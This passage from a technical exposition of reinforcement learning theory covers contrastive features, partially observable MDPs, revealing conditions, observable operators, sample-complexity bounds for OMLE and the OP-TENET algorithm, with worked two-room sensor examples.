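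These results support contrastive features as a practical method, but they do not test the theorem. The theorem requires a finite number of actions, and these robots have continuous ones. The tasks also do not have low rank, because the simulator is deterministic, and a deterministic kernel on a continuous range of states has infinite rank if different states lead to different successors. The tests also do not show how much of the gain comes from better features and how much comes from the bonus.

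The same features also work for learning from a fixed dataset, without exploration. The learner subtracts the bonus instead of adding it, which steers it away from actions that are poorly covered by the data. Uehara and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy whose feature directions the data cover, with coverage measured in the true features φ⋆. Zhang and colleagues tested this variant against six other methods on nine standard datasets of recorded robot motion. It had the best score on four of them, including 99.3 against 66.6 for the runner-up on a mix of average and expert runs of the simulated cheetah. On the hopper's replay data it scored 31.5, while the best method scored 48.6.

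## POMDPs without features: why hidden states are hard

In all the models so far, the agent sees its state, even when it has to learn which features of the state matter. A tabular POMDP hides the state and assumes no structure, so the learner faces S²A unknown transition probabilities and SO unknown emission probabilities at every step. With 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 possible observations and 20 steps, that is 2.8 million unknowns, which is manageable in itself. But some POMDPs with only four states and two possible observations need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. Tabular theory explains why these cases are hard and which powers of S and O remain in the others, which linear features then have to remove.

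### Belief states and histories

An agent that knows the model can keep a belief state b, which lists the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has done and observed. After an action a and a new observation o, the agent updates it in two stages, a prediction and a correction by Bayes' rule:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),  b_new(s′) = 𝕆(o | s′) b̄(s′) / Σₓ 𝕆(o | x) b̄(x).

Suppose the robot is in one of two rooms, left or right, with equal probability, and its sensor reports the wrong room with probability q = 0.1. A first reading of "left" raises the probability that the robot is in the left room to 0.9. The robot then tries to change rooms, which works with probability 0.8, so the probability of left falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the sensor reports "left" again, the probability rises to 0.234/(0.234 + 0.074), about 0.76.

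The future depends on the history only through the belief, so a POMDP is an MDP whose state is the belief. This doesn't help a learner much, because updating the belief requires the transition and observation kernels, which the learner doesn't know. Without them the agent's state is in effect its whole history, and there are O^h A^(h−1) possible histories at step h. With two observations, four actions and 20 steps, there are about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ histories at the last step alone, and a tabular learner that treated each one as a state would need more episodes than that.

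Planning in a POMDP is computationally hard even when the model is known. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, recall that finding the best policy of a known POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Finding the best policy that uses only the current observation is still NP-hard. The guarantees below therefore count episodes rather than computation and assume a planning oracle.

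### The combination lock

The exponential lower bound comes from a POMDP that works like a combination lock. Each step has a good state and a bad state, and the episode starts in the good one. One secret action at each step leads from the good state to the next good state. Every other action leads to the bad state, from which the agent can't return. Both states produce the same observation until the last step, when the good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0.

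The learner therefore finds out from each episode only whether its whole sequence of actions was right. There are A^(H−1) possible sequences, and a failure rules out only the one tried. With four actions and 20 steps, there are 4¹⁹, or about 2.7 × 10¹¹. If the learner could see its state, it could find the secret actions one at a time, in at most 4 × 19 = 76 episodes.

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved that on the order of A^H/ε² episodes are necessary in the worst case, even with only 2H states and deterministic transitions. The bound holds even if the learner is given A^H candidate policies that use only the current observation, and only has to match the best of them. It also holds if the learner is instead given a list of functions that contains the optimal action values. The logarithm of the length of either list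 is only H log A, so a bound polynomial in the logarithm of the number of candidates is impossible here, although it is possible in low-rank MDPs.

The exponent is tight for POMDPs in general. As Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, on the order of A^H/ε² episodes, times a polynomial in S, O and H, are enough for any POMDP. Uniformly random actions match any given policy's actions throughout an episode with probability A^(−H), so enough random episodes will include some that match each policy.

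A POMDP can be hard to learn even when it has more observations than states. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* contains a lock with two good states and two bad states, numbered 1 and 2 within each pair. The observation shows the number but not whether the state is good, and the environment redraws the number at random at every step, so every sequence of numbers is equally likely whatever the agent does. Splitting the observation "2" into four equally likely variants gives five possible observations for four states, but the lock is as hard as before because good state 1 and bad state 1 still have identical columns in the emission matrix.

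### The revealing condition

If the agent's belief before an observation is b, the entries of 𝕆b are the probabilities of the possible observations. Learning becomes feasible when different beliefs always give different vectors 𝕆b. If two beliefs gave the same vector, subtracting the part they share would leave two mixtures over separate sets of states that no amount of data from a single step could distinguish. Liu and colleagues show that no such pair exists exactly when 𝕆 has rank S, which requires at least as many observations as states.

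A matrix either has full rank or it doesn't, but estimates from data always contain some error, so the theorems need a measure of how much inverting 𝕆 can magnify that error. A POMDP is one-step α-revealing if, at every step, some matrix 𝕆⁺ with 1-norm at most 1/α recovers every belief b from 𝕆b. The 1-norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any column, and it bounds how much the matrix can magnify an error. Chen and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition that covers only beliefs the agent can reach.

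For the two rooms and a sensor that is wrong with probability q, the matrices are

𝕆 = [1−q, q; q, 1−q],  𝕆⁻¹ = [1−q, −q; −q, 1−q] / (1−2q),

where a semicolon separates the rows. Each column of the inverse has absolute values that sum to 1/(1−2q). The practical meaning is simple. If the sensor reports "left" in a fraction p of many episodes, the robot was in the left room in a fraction (p − q)/(1 − 2q) of them, so any error in p grows by the factor 1/(1−2q).

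| Sensor error q | 1-norm of the inverse, 1/α | An error of 0.01 in p becomes | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.0125 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.05 | 25 |
| 0.49 | 50 | 0.5 | 2,500 |

At q = 0.5 the inverse does not exist, and the sensor, like the one in the lock, gives no information about the state. The last column matters because errors in observed frequencies shrink with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting a magnification of 1/α takes 1/α² times as many samples.

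The condition is much weaker than requiring each observation to identify the state, as a block MDP does. At q = 0.4 the robot still misreads its room in two episodes out of five. The condition lets the learner work out from many episodes how often each state occurs, but it doesn't ensure that the agent knows its current state.

Liu and colleagues measure the same property by the smallest singular value of 𝕆, which they require to be at least α. For the two rooms this is again 1−2q, but with many observations the two measures can differ widely. For example, a perfect sensor might have O possible readings, with each state spreading its probability evenly over its own O/S readings. Adding up the probabilities of each state's readings recovers the belief without magnifying any error, so α = 1 by the 1-norm. The smallest singular value is √(S/O). For 100 cells and the scanner with 8¹⁰ outputs,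 that is about 0.0003, so the factor 1/α² is about ten million even though the sensor is perfect. A bound in terms of the singular value can thus hide a dependence on O.

When there are more states than observations, a single observation can't separate all beliefs, but several observations may. Suppose two cells of a corridor both face a bare wall, and only one of them has a door in the next cell. The two cells have the same column in 𝕆, but the agent can tell them apart by stepping forward and observing again. The m-step emission-action matrix has one column per state and one row for every combination of m observations and m − 1 actions. Each entry is the probability of those observations if the agent starts in that state and takes those actions. A POMDP is m-step revealing if this matrix has a well-behaved inverse.

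If O^m is at least S, it is enough that at each step one sequence of m − 1 actions reveals the state, even if all other sequences reveal nothing. A larger m always admits more POMDPs. In the combination lock, which is the extreme case, observations reveal the hidden state only over the full length of the episode and only under the right actions.

### Observable operators

The revealing condition also allows a description of the POMDP in which no hidden state appears. Let P₍ₕ,ₐ₎ be the transition matrix for action a at step h, with one column per current state, and let diag(𝕆ₕ(o | ·)) be the diagonal matrix that contains each state's probability of emitting o. The observable operator for observation o and action a is the O × O matrix

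Bₕ(o, a) = 𝕆ₕ₊₁ P₍ₕ,ₐ₎ diag(𝕆ₕ(o | ·)) 𝕆ₕ⁺.

Read from right to left, the four factors turn predicted observation probabilities into a belief, weight each state by how well it explains o, move the states forward under a, and turn the result back into observation probabilities. With b₀ = 𝕆₁μ₁, where μ₁ is the distribution of the first state, the probability of a whole sequence of observations under fixed actions is

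P(o₁, …, o_H | a₁, …, a_(H−1)) = [B_(H−1)(o_(H−1), a_(H−1)) ⋯ B₁(o₁, a₁) b₀] at entry o_H.

For the two rooms with q = 0.1 and a robot that stays where it is, the operator for the reading "left" is

B(left) = [0.91, −0.09; 0.09, 0.09].

Applying the operator to b₀ = (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.41, 0.09), the probabilities that the first two readings are "left, left" and "left, right", respectively. The operator has a negative entry, so its entries are not probabilities, but the products of such operators with b₀ always are.

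A learner can estimate the operators by counting pairs and triples of consecutive observations. One matrix holds the probabilities of all pairs, and another holds those of all triples with middle observation o. The operator for o maps the first matrix to the second. In the example, the pairs "left, left" and "right, left" have probabilities 0.41 and 0.09. Applying the operator for "left" gives 0.91 × 0.41 − 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.365, the probability of three "left" readings in a row. OOM-UCB, the algorithm of *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, keeps every model whose operators fit the counted pairs and triples to within the sampling error. It then plays the optimal policy of the model with the highest optimal value.

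The operators spare the learner from finding the true kernels, which may be impossible. If every policy reaches some state with only tiny probability, the learner never gets enough data about it. The operator is then inaccurate in the direction of that state, but the error enters the predicted probability of a trajectory multiplied by the probability of visiting the state, so it hardly matters. (The vectors that the operators act on are a simple case of a predictive state.)

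### Optimistic maximum likelihood

Liu and colleagues replaced the counting with maximum likelihood. Their algorithm, OMLE, repeats three operations:

1. Among all α-revealing models with S states, keep those whose log-likelihood on the past episodes is within β of the highest.
2. Find the model and policy in this set with the highest value.
3. Play that policy for one episode and add the result to the data.

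The margin β is of order H(S²A + SO), the number of unknown probabilities, up to logarithms. With it the true model stays in the set with high probability. For one-step revealing POMDPs the regret is

Õ( (S²AO/α²) · √((S²A + SO)K) · poly(H) ),

where α is the smallest singular value of the emission matrices.

Each factor comes from a separate step of the proof. Optimism bounds the shortfall of a policy by H times the total difference between the trajectory probabilities in the chosen model and in the true one. Liu and colleagues write both probabilities as products of operators and replace one operator at a time. The inverse of 𝕆 magnifies each replacement error by at most √S/α, which gives the first such factor. The likelihood margin guarantees that the chosen model predicts trajectories well under all past policies, with squared errors that sum to about β, and β contributes the S²A + SO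 term. Converting this guarantee about trajectories into one about single operators adds a second factor of √S/α.

The new policy may still visit beliefs that past policies did not. Beliefs have S coordinates, so an argument like the elliptical potential limits how often this can happen. The likelihood bounds sums of absolute errors rather than sums of squares, so this argument contributes a factor of S instead of the usual √S. The proof bounds the errors of the OA operators at each step separately and adds them, which contributes a factor of OA. Multiplying these factors by (√S/α)² gives S²AO/α². Liu and colleagues remark that more active exploration removes the factor of O outside the square root. The O inside it remains because the learner still has to fit a table of SO emission probabilities.

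For m-step revealing POMDPs, the agent also has to take actions that reveal the state. OMLE then plays its chosen policy for the first h steps of an episode and random actions afterwards, once for each h up to H − m. Random actions match a particular test of m − 1 actions with probability 1/A^(m−1), so the number of actions enters exponentially. The chosen policies have a total shortfall of

Õ( (S²A^(3m−2)/α²) · √((S²A + SO)K) · poly(H) ).

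This is not a regret bound, since the agent never plays these policies in full. Exploring first and then committing to one policy gives regret of order K^(2/3).

Chen and colleagues restate a sharper result from 2022, which holds for OMLE and two other algorithms. With total reward at most 1 and their definition of α,

S²OA^m (1 + SA/O) H³ / (α²ε²)

episodes are enough. For 100 cells, four moves, 20 steps, a one-step revealing sensor with 1,000 readings and ε = 0.05, this is 1.8 × 10¹⁴/α² episodes, ignoring constants. A robot that sees its cell needs 3.2 million at the same relative accuracy. With the scanner's 8¹⁰ readings the count rises to about 1.4 × 10²⁰/α².

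OMLE is also computationally infeasible at scale. Finding the most favourable model by enumerating a fine grid of models takes time exponential in H(S²A + SO), and it requires solving a hard planning problem for each model on the grid.

### How much of S and O is forced

The lower bounds of Chen and colleagues nearly match these rates. The table gives the best upper bounds known when the paper appeared. It omits powers of H, constants and logarithms, and assumes that O is at least of order SA.

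| Class and goal | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One-step revealing, episodes | S√O·A/(α²ε²) | S²OA/(α²ε²) |
| m-step revealing (m ≥ 2), episodes | (S^1.5 + SA)√O·A^(m−1)/(α²ε²) | S²OA^m/(α²ε²) |
| One-step revealing, regret | √(S√O·A·K)/α | √(S²O²A·K)/α |
| m-step revealing (m ≥ 2), regret | (S√O·A^m/α²)^(1/3) K^(2/3) | (S²OA^m/α²)^(1/3) K^(2/3) |

In the tabular model, any bound must therefore depend on both the number of states S and the number of observations O. The dependence is at least √O and, for m ≥ 2, at least S^1.5, compared with S when the state is visible. For the scanner, √O is 32,768.

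The square root comes from a classical problem in statistics, testing whether a distribution is uniform. Suppose a die with O faces is either fair or biased, and the bias makes half of the faces more likely by a fraction σ and the other half less likely. The tester doesn't know which faces are which, so no single face is informative and the tester has to look for repeated outcomes. Among n throws of a fair die, about n²/(2O) pairs match, with random fluctuations of order n/√O. The bias adds about σ²n²/(2O) matching pairs, which stand out from the fluctuations only when n reaches about √O/σ². Estimating the probability of every face would take on the order of O throws.

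Chen and colleagues build this test into a combination lock. The agent starts in the visible tree of the tabular lower bound, where one secret combination of step, leaf and action now leads to the good state with probability ε. It then faces a lock with an unknown password. At any step it may instead take a known revealing action, which ends the episode without reward and throws the die once. The die is biased if the state was good and fair if it was bad. To check one combination, the agent either guesses the password, which takes exponentially many attempts, or throws the die. Because the good state is rare, the bias is only about αε, so a check takes √O/(α²ε²) episodes, and there are HSA combinations to check. The extra √S for m ≥ 2 comes from S parallel locks with the same password and different dice.

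The same construction explains the K^(2/3) regret. No action both reveals the state and earns reward, so the agent gives up reward whenever it gathers information. In a one-step revealing POMDP, the agent gets information about the state whatever it does, and regret of order √K is possible. Chen and colleagues suggest that requiring every action sequence to be revealing might restore √K regret for m ≥ 2, but they leave this open.

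The one-step lower bound applies only when α ≤ 1/(5H), which for 20 steps means sensors about as bad as a two-room sensor with q of 0.495 or more. Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm that solves their m-step examples at the rate S^1.5·√O·A^m/(α²ε²), so these examples cannot show that the larger powers S² and O are necessary. Closing that gap would take either harder examples or better algorithms. The hard examples do show that a bound without O must exclude emission tables in which each of O readings can be a little more or less likely independently of the others.

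The factors 1/α² and 1/ε² multiply in general, but not when transitions are deterministic. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* gives an algorithm for the deterministic case that needs about H²SA/min{ε/(√O·H), ξ}² samples, where ξ is the smallest distance between two columns of an emission matrix. Repeating the same actions always leads to the same hidden state, so the learner can average its observations until it can identify the state. The algorithm also runs in polynomial time, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty comes from random transitions.

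### Known sensors and recovered parameters

In robotics, a sensor's properties are often known in advance, and only the environment's dynamics are unknown. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (Russo, Metelli and Restelli, 2025) studies this case for tasks that never end. The learner records the observations immediately before and after each use of an action a. The frequencies of these observation pairs are a known linear function of the frequencies of the hidden state pairs, so the learner can invert the function and recover the transition matrix for a. The sensor's magnification applies twice because both observations in a pair need correcting. For the two rooms, the combined magnification is 1.6 at q = 0.1 and 2,500 at q = 0.49.

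Earlier estimators of this kind required policies that take every action with some minimum probability, or could not combine data from different policies. Russo and colleagues remove both restrictions and obtain a regret of order √(T log T) against the best policy that acts on beliefs, given a planning oracle. They assume that every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. Under this assumption, errors in the belief fade over time, and the agent keeps visiting all states without planning to. The corridor and the combination lock both violate it. In the corridor, for example, the robot cannot jump from cell 3 to cell 50. The √T result therefore does not address how to explore when some states are hard to reach.

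Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* that Russo and co-workers have since extended the method to unknown sensors with the same rate. Zhang and colleagues study when a model that fits the data well must also have nearly the right kernels. Their bound applies to any candidate model, however it was found, and depends on the gap between its log-likelihood and that of the true model. For a fixed candidate, with probability 1 − δ, the squared distances between its predictions of the next observation and the true probabilities sum to at most 4(gap + 2 log(1/δ)). If the gap is 10 after 10,000 steps and δ = 0.01, the sum is at most 77, and a typical prediction is off by about 0.09 in total over the possible observations.

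Good predictions of single observations constrain the emission matrix, and good predictions of consecutive pairs constrain the transitions. To turn this into a bound on the kernels, Zhang and colleagues need the agent's beliefs to vary enough along the way. When there are no more states than observations, they ensure this with a revealing sensor, a policy that tries every action, a hidden state that keeps returning everywhere, and transition matrices of full rank. They then extend the result to POMDPs with more states than observations, for which they give the first finite-sample guarantee of full recovery. The rank condition conflicts with the structure that makes features useful. On the floor with three lifts, the transition matrix of each move has rank at most 3 for 100 cells, so it fails the condition as stated. (The paper also has a relaxed version that constrains the transition kernel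 as a whole.)

Without such conditions, some parameters cannot be learned from any amount of data. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, construct two POMDPs whose transitions differ among states that look alike, yet which give the same probability to every sequence of observations under every sequence of actions. Their method uses one long run of random actions to recover the number of states and the kernels up to a grouping of the states. Two states fall in the same group if they have the same observation distributions under all actions whose transition matrices have full rank. If no two states share a group, as in the standard test problem Tiger, the method recovers the whole model. Its guarantee holds in the limit of infinite data and does not bound the number of steps needed.

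The ambiguity doesn't matter for finding a good policy as long as the reward depends only on what the agent observes, because every policy then has the same value in both POMDPs. It matters if someone later assigns a reward to a particular hidden state, such as an unlocked position inside a mechanism. OMLE and OOM-UCB have bounds polynomial in S, O and 1/α because they only have to predict observations, which doesn't require resolving the ambiguity.

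## Linear POMDPs with known features: the OP-TENET algorithm

Cai, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning from Partial Observation*, replaced the transition and emission tables of a tabular POMDP with mixtures of distributions that the learner knows in advance. Their algorithm, OP-TENET (Optimistic Exploration via Adversarial Integral Equation), finds an ε-optimal policy after a number of episodes that is polynomial in H, A, the number of known distributions and two constants that measure how well the data separate those distributions. The number of episodes does not depend on S or O, and the states and observations may be continuous. Cai and colleagues presented this as the first polynomial bound for POMDPs independent of both S and O.

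### What the learner must know

The learner starts with a set Θ of candidate models, one of which is the true one. Each candidate θ specifies a transition kernel and an emission kernel for every step. The learner also knows d_s distributions ψ₁, …, ψ_{d_s} over hidden states, and d_o distributions φ₁, …, φ_{d_o} over triples of successive observations. For every candidate model, three statements must hold:

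- For every state s and action a, the distribution of the next state is a mixture of the ψᵢ.
- For every policy, action a and observation o, the distribution of the state at step h, given that the agent took action a and then observed o at step h + 1, is a mixture of the ψᵢ.
- For every policy up to step h and every pair of actions a, a′ taken at steps h and h + 1, the distribution of (oₕ, oₕ₊₁, oₕ₊₂) is a mixture of the φⱼ.

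The mixture weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the distributions lie in the convex hulls of the ψᵢ and the φⱼ. The learner does not know the weights.

Observations must also carry enough information about the state. Let 𝕆ₕ be the operator that turns a distribution of states into the distribution of observations it produces. For each candidate model there must be a known function Zₕ(s, o) that undoes 𝕆ₕ on every linear combination f of the ψᵢ:

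Σₒ Zₕ(s, o) (𝕆ₕf)(o) = f(s),  with Σₛ |Zₕ(s, o)| ≤ γ for every o.

(For continuous states and observations, integrals replace the sums.) In the example with two rooms and a sensor that is wrong with probability q, Z is the inverse of the emission matrix, and γ = 1/(1 − 2q). So γ is the inverse of the revealing constant in the tabular theory. The requirement is weaker than the tabular one because Z only has to separate mixtures of the ψᵢ. For example, a floor with 100 cells and 12 possible readings can satisfy it if d_s is at most 12, even though no 12 × 100 emission matrix has a left inverse on all distributions of cells.

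The last ingredient is a kernel function 𝒦(x, y), a number between −1 and 1 that measures how similar two triples of observations are. Let Gᵢⱼ be the average similarity between a triple drawn from φᵢ and one drawn independently from φⱼ. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix G must be some α > 0. If G = [0.5, 0.4; 0.4, 0.5], for example, the two distributions produce similar triples and α is only 0.1. (This α is unrelated to the revealing constant, for which tabular papers use the same letter.)

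### A structure that meets the assumptions

Cai and colleagues show that the mixture conditions hold for what they call linear kernel POMDPs, in which

Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = u(s′)ᵀ Mₕ,ₐ v(s),  𝕆ₕ(o | s) = q(o)ᵀ gₕ(s).

Here u lists d_u known distributions over states, v lists d_v known nonnegative features of the current state, and q lists d_q known distributions over observations. The learner knows neither the d_u × d_v matrices Mₕ,ₐ nor the functions gₕ. The mixture conditions then hold with

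d_s ≤ d_u(d_v + 1)  and  d_o ≤ d_q³.

The floor with three lifts fits this form if the robot knows where each lift lets it out, and if the chance that a move leads into a given lift depends only on the zone of the floor. With four zones, d_u = 3 and d_v = 4, and each move has an unknown 3 × 4 table. Before any later observation, the distribution of the robot's cell is a mixture of the three exit distributions. The next observation gives evidence about which lift the robot took, and so about the zone it was in, but not about its position within that zone. Conditioning on this observation therefore changes only the weights of the zones. Every resulting distribution is a mixture of the 12 distributions "exit of lift i, restricted to zone j". The three exit distributions are also mixtures of these 12, so d_s = 12, whether the floor has 100 cells or a million.

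For the sensor, suppose each scanner reading comes from one of d_q known patterns, and gₕ(s) gives the probability of each pattern in cell s. The φⱼ are then the d_q³ products of patterns for three successive readings. The patterns must also separate the 12 state distributions. If those distributions are linearly independent, d_q must be at least 12. With d_q = 12, d_o = 12³ = 1,728.

Cai and colleagues obtain the left inverse from the observation distributions that the ψᵢ produce. If these distributions are linearly independent, in a sense that a second kernel function makes precise, an explicit formula gives Z and an upper bound on γ. For finite S and O, and ψᵢ that each put all their weight on one state, the condition reduces to linearly independent columns of the emission matrix, as in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*. The bound on γ can be loose. For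 a perfect sensor with one reading per state, the exact norm is 1, but the formula gives S.

### The bridge function

A learner that wants to evaluate a policy π can apply the Bellman equation to histories. Let τₕ be the history up to and including the observation oₕ, and define

(ℙₕ f)(τₕ) = E[f(τₕ₊₁) | τₕ],

where the agent picks its action by π and the expectation is over the next observation. If R is the total reward of a complete episode, applying ℙ_H, then ℙ_(H−1), and so on back to ℙ₁ gives the policy's expected reward. But ℙₕ contains a separate distribution of the next observation for every history, and there are far too many histories to estimate them all.

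OP-TENET replaces ℙₕ with an operator that needs only the current observation, and the function Z makes this possible. Write "past" for everything up to and including the action aₕ₋₁. Then, for every past,

E[Zₕ(s, oₕ) | past] = P(sₕ = s | past).

Suppose the two-room sensor is wrong with probability 0.1. The reading "left" then gives the left room weight 1.125 and the right room weight −0.125, and the reading "right" gives the reverse. If the left room is 70% likely given the past, the sensor reports "left" with probability 0.66, and the average weight for the left room is 0.66 × 1.125 − 0.34 × 0.125 = 0.70. The weights from a single reading cannot be a belief, since one of them is negative, but their average over readings equals the belief given the past.

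Statisticians who study causal inference call such a function a bridge function, because it recovers the distribution of an unobserved variable from an observed proxy. Uehara, Sekhari and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems*, applied this idea directly to value functions. Their "value link functions" take recent and future observations and stand in for a value function of the hidden state.

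### The finite-memory Bellman operator

With the bridge function, each candidate model assigns a weight to every pair of successive observations (õ, õ′), given the reading o that the agent actually received and an action a:

Wₕ,ₐ(o; õ, õ′) = Σₛ Zₕ(s, o) · P(oₕ = õ, oₕ₊₁ = õ′ | sₕ = s, aₕ = a).

The finite-memory Bellman operator is then

(𝔹ₕ f)(past, o) = Σ f(past, õ, a, õ′) Wₕ,ₐ(o; õ, õ′),  with a = π(past, õ),

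where the sum runs over all õ and õ′. The operator uses the actual reading o only to weight the hidden states. It then discards o, and the model supplies a new reading õ for the same step together with the reading õ′ for the next one. The policy chooses its action as if it had seen õ.

Suppose the robot stays in its room. If the sensor reports "left", the weights are 0.91 for the pair "left, left", 0.09 for "left, right", 0.09 for "right, left" and −0.09 for "right, right". If it reports "right", they are −0.09, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.91, in the same order. When the two rooms are equally likely, the weights average to 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41, which are the true probabilities of the four pairs. In the tabular theory, 0.91 and −0.09 are also entries of the observable operator for "left". OP-TENET estimates the same objects as the tabular algorithm OOM-UCB, but in a form that also works for continuous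 observations.

In general, for every past and every bounded function f,

E[(𝔹ₕ f)(τₕ) | past] = E[(ℙₕ f)(τₕ) | past].

On the left, averaging Z over the actual reading gives the distribution of the state, so averaging W gives the true joint distribution of the two observations. Both sides therefore equal the expected value of f(τₕ₊₁) given the past. The two operators usually give different results for an individual reading, but this does not affect the value of a policy, which is an average over readings. With Vₕ = 𝔹ₕ ⋯ 𝔹_H R, the expected value of V₁(o₁) is the expected total reward of π. Each Vₕ includes past as well as future rewards, because R includes the rewards of the whole episode.

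The negative weights could have made this construction useless. Each application of 𝔹 can enlarge a function by a factor of γ, and H applications might enlarge it by γ^H. But Cai and colleagues prove that

Vₕ(past, o) = Σₛ Zₕ(s, o) · E[total reward | sₕ = s, past].

The bridge functions of later steps average out, and only the one for step h remains. So |Vₕ| is at most γH, and the final bound is polynomial in γ.

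### Estimating the operator with test functions

The learner has to find a model whose weights W are right. It collects triples X = (oₕ₋₁, oₕ, oₕ₊₁) from episodes in which it took fixed actions a and a′ at steps h − 1 and h. For any test function f of a triple, let

(𝔽f)(X) = Σ f(oₕ₋₁, õ, õ′) Wₕ,ₐ′(oₕ; õ, õ′).

This depends only on the first two observations of the triple. Under the true model, 𝔽f and f have the same expectation for every bounded f, so the true model can be used to compute the distribution of all three observations from that of the first two.

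For the two rooms, let f be 1 for three "left" readings in a row and 0 otherwise. The true weights give the true probability, 0.365, as the observable operator did. A candidate model in which the sensor is wrong with probability 0.2 has weights 0.84 and −0.16 instead of 0.91 and −0.09. It gives 0.41 × 0.84 − 0.09 × 0.16 = 0.33, which is off by 0.035. The error has the same size on each of the eight possible triples, so a test function equal to 1 or −1 on each triple, with its sign matching the error, gives a total discrepancy of 0.28.

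OP-TENET scores a model by its largest discrepancy with the recorded data over all steps, pairs of actions, and test functions with values between −1 and 1. The best model has the lowest score. Cai and colleagues took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real data. Here the model produces the triples and the test function is the discriminator.

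With continuous observations, unrestricted test functions would reject every model, including the true one. A test function could be 1 on exactly the triples in the data and 0 everywhere else, so that its average over the data is 1 but its expected value under any model with a continuous distribution is 0. OP-TENET prevents this by smoothing the data before it applies a test function. It replaces the recorded triples with the linear combination of the φⱼ that is closest to them, as measured by the kernel. To find the coefficients, it computes the average similarity between the recorded triples and draws from each φⱼ, and multiplies the resulting vector by G⁻¹. These d_o coefficients summarise the data, however many triples the learner has collected. A test function can then no longer single out individual triples.

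After k iterations, the smoothed distribution differs from the true one by at most

(d_o^(3/2)/α) · √(8 log(2KHA²/δ)/k)

in total absolute difference, for all steps, pairs of actions and iterations at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike the bounds for low-rank MDPs, this error does not depend on the number of candidates. Θ can even be infinite, because the uncertainty concerns only the d_o coefficients of the observed triples.

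### Exploration and planning

OP-TENET starts with an arbitrary policy π₀ and repeats three operations. In iteration k it does the following:

1. For every step h from 2 to H and every pair of actions (a, a′), the agent plays one episode. It follows πₖ₋₁ for the first h − 2 actions, then takes a and a′ whatever it observes, records (oₕ₋₁, oₕ, oₕ₊₁) and ends the episode.
2. The learner keeps every model whose largest discrepancy is at most β/√k.
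3. Among the remaining models, it finds the model and policy with the highest expected total reward. This policy is πₖ.

One iteration takes (H − 1)A² episodes, which is 304 for a robot with four moves and 20 steps, and 900 for a problem with ten actions and ten steps. The forced actions ensure that the data cover every pair of actions at every step, even those the current policy would never choose. They also mean that the agent never follows πₖ for a whole episode during learning, so the theorem bounds the shortfall of the policies rather than the agent's regret. After K iterations, the agent picks one of π₁, …, π_K at random.

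### The theorem and its exponents

Cai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average shortfall of π₁, …, π_K is at most

4 d_s γ² β H² A² log K / √K + 4 d_s γ H² / K,

provided that β is at least

(d_o^(3/2) (γ + 1)/α) · √(8 log(2KHA²/δ)).

The second term of the bound soon becomes negligible. Setting the first term equal to ε, solving for K and inserting the smallest allowed β gives

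K ≈ 128 d_s² d_o³ γ⁴(γ + 1)² H⁴A⁴ / (α²ε²)

iterations, up to logarithms. For large γ, the product γ⁴(γ + 1)² is about γ⁶. With about HA² episodes per iteration, the total is of order

d_s² d_o³ γ⁶ H⁵ A⁶ / (α²ε²)

episodes. Each step of the proof contributes a factor to the shortfall, and the square of that factor appears in K.

| Step of the proof | Factor in the shortfall | Factor in K |
|---|---|---|
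| Estimating the distributions of triples | d_o^(3/2)/α | d_o³/α² |
| Carrying this error through the model's weights W | γ + 1 | about γ² |
| Size of the value functions Vₕ | γH | γ²H² |
| Converting errors in observations into errors in states | γ | γ² |
| Summing over all pairs of actions | A² | A⁴ |
| Transferring errors from past policies to a new one | d_s | d_s² |
| Summing over the steps of the episode | H | H² |

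The factor d_s comes from an argument like the elliptical potential argument for linear MDPs. Under any policy, the hidden state's distribution at a given step is a mixture Σ cᵢψᵢ. The data limit the chosen model's error averaged over all past policies, so the error can be large on ψᵢ only if those policies gave ψᵢ little total weight. A new policy that gives ψᵢ a lot of weight exposes the error and adds to that total. For each i, the ratios of new weight to accumulated weight add up to at most about 2 log K, and summing over i gives 2d_s log K. The weights must be nonnegative for this argument to work, which is why the assumptions require mixtures and not just linear combinations.

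The sixth power of γ makes the bound very sensitive to the quality of the sensor. In the two-room example, γ rises from 1.25 to 5 when the sensor's error probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, which multiplies γ⁶ by 4⁶ = 4,096. The exact expression, γ⁴(γ + 1)², grows by a factor of about 1,800. The best tabular bounds grow with γ², so the same change multiplies them by only 16. Cai and colleagues describe γ as a measure of the fundamental difficulty of the problem. The known lower bounds support this only up to γ², so the other four powers may come from the proof.

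The bound on the number of episodes also depends more strongly on d_o and α than the algorithm requires. The true distribution of triples is a mixture of the φⱼ, so smoothing cannot increase the kernel distance between the data and the true distribution. Before smoothing, this distance is at most about 1/√k. If the vector of coefficients is off by Δ, the squared distance after smoothing is ΔᵀGΔ, which is at least α‖Δ‖². The total absolute error is at most the sum of the |Δⱼ|, which is at most √d_o ‖Δ‖, or about √(d_o/(αk)). Using this estimate replaces d_o³/α² by d_o/α in the number of episodes and changes nothing else in the proof.

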